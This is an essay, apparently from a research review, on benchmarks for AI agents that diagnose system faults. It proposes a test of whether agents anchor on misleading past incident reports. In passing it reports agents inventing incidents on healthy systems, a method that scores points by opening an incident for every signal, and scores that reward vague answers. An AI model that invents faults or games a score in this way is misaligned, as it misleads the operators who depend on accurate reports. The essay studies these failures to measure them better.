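In SRE-Marathon, the test software calls the agent every two minutes. Each fault lasts between four and twelve minutes before the software removes it, and about six are active at a time. The list of alerts keeps growing, so late in a run it includes many from faults that no longer exist. For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point if it groups the alerts correctly, another third if it then names the cause, and the last third if it then repairs the fault.

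The best method, which combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with one model call per turn, scored 41.3. A script without a language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Tian and colleagues used two inexpensive models, so stronger models might do better.

Of the 69 actions the best method took, 46% hit no live fault. Some may have been attempts to repair faults that had already ended, and others may have targeted the wrong program. The published counts don't separate these cases, so we can't tell from them how often stale alerts misled the agent.

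The score also doesn't penalize invented incidents. One method opened a separate incident for every distinct signal and scored 25.6 without correctly locating any cause. No new faults occur in the last 30 minutes of each run, so for much of that time the system should be healthy while the alert list is full of finished incidents. If the score penalized false reports, this period would be an excellent no-fault control, a test in which the right answer is that nothing is wrong.

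*Cloud-OpsBench* caused each fault in a real system, confirmed its effects and stored the answers to hundreds of possible queries. Every agent therefore investigates the same incident but chooses its own queries. The evidence score depends on a list of facts the agent must establish. For example, if a service can't find its programs because their labels don't match, the agent has to see both the label the service looks for and the one the programs carry.

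The recordings begin at the last healthy check before each fault, so they contain no older history that could mislead an agent. The benchmark's closest test of old evidence is an experiment that gave agents successful past investigations, which helped on the web shop but not on the ticket-booking system. The researchers split the cases of each root cause between a pool of past investigations and the test, but kept only the investigations that GPT-5 had got right. In the main test, GPT-5 solved none of the hard faults on the ticket-booking system, so the pool probably held few or no matching investigations for those faults, and agents would have received investigations of other causes. The published averages combine cases with and without matching investigations, so they can't show how much each contributed.

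Tran and colleagues removed from each incident's summary the sentences that revealed the cause, then scored the models by how closely their answers resembled the engineers' account. People examined 375 predicted causes from three models and judged 99 correct, but only seven of those were precise. Giving GPT-4.1 the five most similar past reports raised its score for similarity of meaning from 81.7 to 82.4 on Microsoft Azure incidents and left it almost unchanged on Google Cloud incidents. The models had no live system to query, so the benchmark can't test whether they would reject a past cause after checking it.

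### A proposed test

The test described here is a proposal, not an established benchmark. The closest published design comes from a machine-learning paper, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). Agents worked through a series of related tasks with notes from earlier tasks in the series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Relevant notes did not reliably improve the final results. For two of the four models, unrelated notes helped about as much as relevant ones, which suggests that an agent can benefit from having notes without using the task-specific information in them. However, the unrelated notes were not written to point to a plausible wrong answer, so the comparison doesn't measure whether agents anchor on one.

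A tester could start with pairs of faults that produce the same symptoms. For example, payments might be slow because a new release leaks memory or because the database has run out of connections. The tester writes one incident report about each cause and pairs each report with each fault. The memory leak report is a matching precedent when the release is leaking memory and a misleading one when the database has run out of connections. Since the report's text is the same in both cases, differences in length, style or detail can't explain the results.

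The tester also varies the live evidence. It is decisive if at least one available query can tell the two causes apart, such as a count of open connections. It is ambiguous if those queries time out and everything else fits both causes. This gives six conditions:

| Precedent | Decisive live evidence | Ambiguous live evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Name the true cause | Report that both causes are possible |
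| Matching | Check the precedent and name the true cause | Favour the precedent's cause, but don't call it confirmed |
| Misleading | Reject the precedent and name the true cause | Same as for a matching precedent |

When the live evidence is ambiguous, the agent can't know whether the precedent matches, so counting correct answers would mostly reward luck. Asking the agent for a probability is fairer. If it knows that 60% of such precedents have matched, and has no other reason to prefer either cause, it should assign a probability of about 60% to the precedent's cause.

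No-fault controls use the same alerts and reports on a healthy system. In one such case, the healthy shop in *Causely* (2026), some agents reported incidents that had not happened. To add stale logs, the tester can restart a program, let it recover and begin the investigation an hour later. Clark and colleagues' software can already create such brief disturbances. The tester can also vary the question to the agent, as in *STALE*, by asking about the old cause, assuming it or not mentioning it.

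The test has four main measures:

- **Precedent benefit** is accuracy with a matching precedent minus accuracy with none.
- **Anchoring** is how often the agent names the misleading precedent's cause when it has that precedent, minus how often it names the same cause with no precedent.
- **The re-checking rate** is the share of runs with a precedent in which the agent makes a live query that could rule out the precedent's cause before it gives a diagnosis.
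- **The rate of invented incidents** is the share of no-fault controls in which the agent reports a fault.

The anchoring measure subtracts the rate without the misleading report because an agent may suspect the wrong cause from the symptoms alone. If the copier blames exhausted connections in 45% of runs with the report and 10% without it, its anchoring is 35 points. Of these, 30 come from lost correct answers, since its accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, and the other five come from runs in which it would otherwise have blamed a different wrong cause.

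A test should measure anchoring on a precedent separately for cases where the live evidence is decisive and cases where it is ambiguous. Anchoring should be higher in the ambiguous cases, because following a precedent is reasonable when nothing else separates the possible causes. If an agent anchors equally in both, the live evidence isn't changing how much it trusts the precedent.

A query counts as re-checking only if its result could have changed the diagnosis. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that remembered checking routines sometimes gave coding agents false confidence, because the agents ran superficial tests and missed the requirements. In the payment example, tallying the database's open connections would qualify, but checking that the database responds would not, because it would respond under either cause.

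### When history helps on balance

A matching precedent raises the copier's accuracy by 20 points, and a misleading one lowers it by 30. If a share m of the retrieved precedents match, the average change in accuracy is:

20m − 30(1 − m) = 50m − 30

This is positive only when m is above 60%. In general, the break-even share is the loss from a misleading precedent divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a matching one. The checker gains six points from a matching precedent and loses four from a misleading one, so it breaks even at 40%.

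An agent that checks its precedents can therefore use a less accurate search. In the SDO experiment, 48% of the playbooks that detectors suggested were relevant. If the rest were as harmful as misleading precedents, reading the suggested playbooks would lower the copier's score by six points and raise the checker's by almost one. Many irrelevant playbooks are probably easier to reject than a report with identical symptoms, so the actual harm could be smaller.

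These estimates need a large test. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n scenarios is √(p(1−p)/n), and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. With 100 separate scenarios for each condition, the copier's results would be:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no precedent | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Benefit of a matching precedent | 20 points | 8 to 32 points |
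| Cost of a misleading precedent | 30 points | 17 to 43 points |
| Break-even share | 60% | 37% to 83% |

A hundred scenarios per condition can show that precedents affect the agent, but they hardly narrow down the break-even share. Using the same faults in every condition makes the comparison more precise. If a matching precedent corrects 25 diagnoses out of 100 and spoils five, the benefit is still 20 points, but the margin of error shrinks from about 12 points to 10. With separate scenarios for each condition, a margin of five points would take about 600 scenarios per condition. An agent that invents no incidents in 100 no-fault control runs could still invent them in up to 3.6% of such runs overall.

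Repeating a scenario is no substitute for adding new ones. In Tacheny's test, Claude Opus 4.7 named the right equipment and type of cause in all 90 runs, but these were nine scenarios run ten times each. Counted by scenario, that is nine successes out of nine, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 66%. Results can also vary widely with the choice of faults. Tian and colleagues ran one agent on the same application with three different fault schedules, and it scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0.

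### Leaks and clues in the test

The most serious leak is a report written after the incident. Tran and colleagues used 70% of each service's reports as possible precedents and tested on the other 30%, but they don't mention splitting the reports by date. Like Meta's replays, *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) avoids such leaks. It tests agents on software for autonomous heavy vehicles, showing them the code as it was just before the fix, with limited earlier history.

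A date limit can't remove what a model learned in training, which may include the public incident reports. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* reduced a similar risk by giving well-known datasets neutral names. A tester can likewise rename programs and change identifying details, as long as the replacements are consistent across logs, code and reports.

Dates can also give away the answer if every misleading precedent is older than every matching one. In one of Tacheny's scenarios, queries had been slow since Friday, and an old note described a memory leak from two months earlier that engineers had fully patched. All four models did about as well on the three scenarios with distracting notes as on the three simplest ones. This is encouraging, but a note that records the fix is much easier to dismiss than one that is out of date with nothing to show it.

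Each report in the proposed test matches one fault and is misleading for the other, so an agent can't tell from a report's date whether it matches the fault at hand. The tester should still vary the reports' ages to see whether agents give recent ones too much weight. The agent's clock must also agree with the recording's timestamps. Otherwise, live readings recorded in March will look nine months old to an agent whose clock is set to December.

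### Live systems and recordings

Live tests give agents different evidence even when the planted fault is the same, because traffic, retries and automatic repairs can make the fault worse in one run than in another. An agent may then seem less anchored to old evidence only because its live evidence was clearer. Recordings give every agent the same evidence, so they are better for comparing the six conditions.

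A frozen recording can't test whether an agent takes a new reading when an old one has become stale. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, the same query always returns the same answer, and one of its measures counts repeated queries as redundant. To test this, the tester would have to record the answers at several times and return the one that matches the time on the agent's clock. For example, if a fault clears at 14:10, a query at 14:12 should show the recovery.

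Recordings also have gaps. When an agent makes a query that nobody recorded, *Cloud-OpsBench* returns an error or an empty result. An empty result could lead the agent to reject the true cause because of a flaw in the test. A separate "not recorded" message would prevent this. The tester can then confirm the main results with a smaller number of live runs.

### Scoring the diagnosis

Scores based on wording can reward an answer that only restates the problem. In one incident from Tran and colleagues, a change to a load balancer's configuration stopped customers from attaching files to support requests. A model blamed an unspecified problem with the "backend service, API, or database". Its answer missed the cause but scored highly because it repeated words such as "file upload" and "users".

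Strict matching, by contrast, can reject correct diagnoses. Tian and colleagues give no credit for a correct cause if its wording isn't on their list. Tacheny required agents to cite exactly the right evidence, and three of Claude's correct diagnoses failed because they also cited healthy machines that had helped it rule out other explanations.

Clark and colleagues have a language model judge each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and what it affects. A diagnosis needs at least seven positive answers to pass. The judge agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Scoring can be simpler in a test for anchoring, because the tester only needs to know whether the agent named the first cause of the pair, the second or neither.

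### Penalties that teach agents to ignore history

An agent that never opens an old report has an anchoring score of zero. If a team chooses or trains agents on that measure alone, it will favour those that ignore history and will lose the benefit of matching precedents. Similarly, an agent that never reports a fault invents no incidents. The team therefore needs to report each error rate alongside the benefit that an overcautious agent would give up.

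Training on an even mix of matching and misleading precedents could teach the copier to stop reading them, because reading them lowers its accuracy by five points at that mix. If 90% of precedents match in actual use, not reading them would lower its accuracy by 15 points. An even mix is fine for testing, because the tester can weight the results by the real match rate afterwards. Training cases should stay closer to the real rate, but include enough misleading precedents that an agent scores higher by checking each precedent than by copying or ignoring it.
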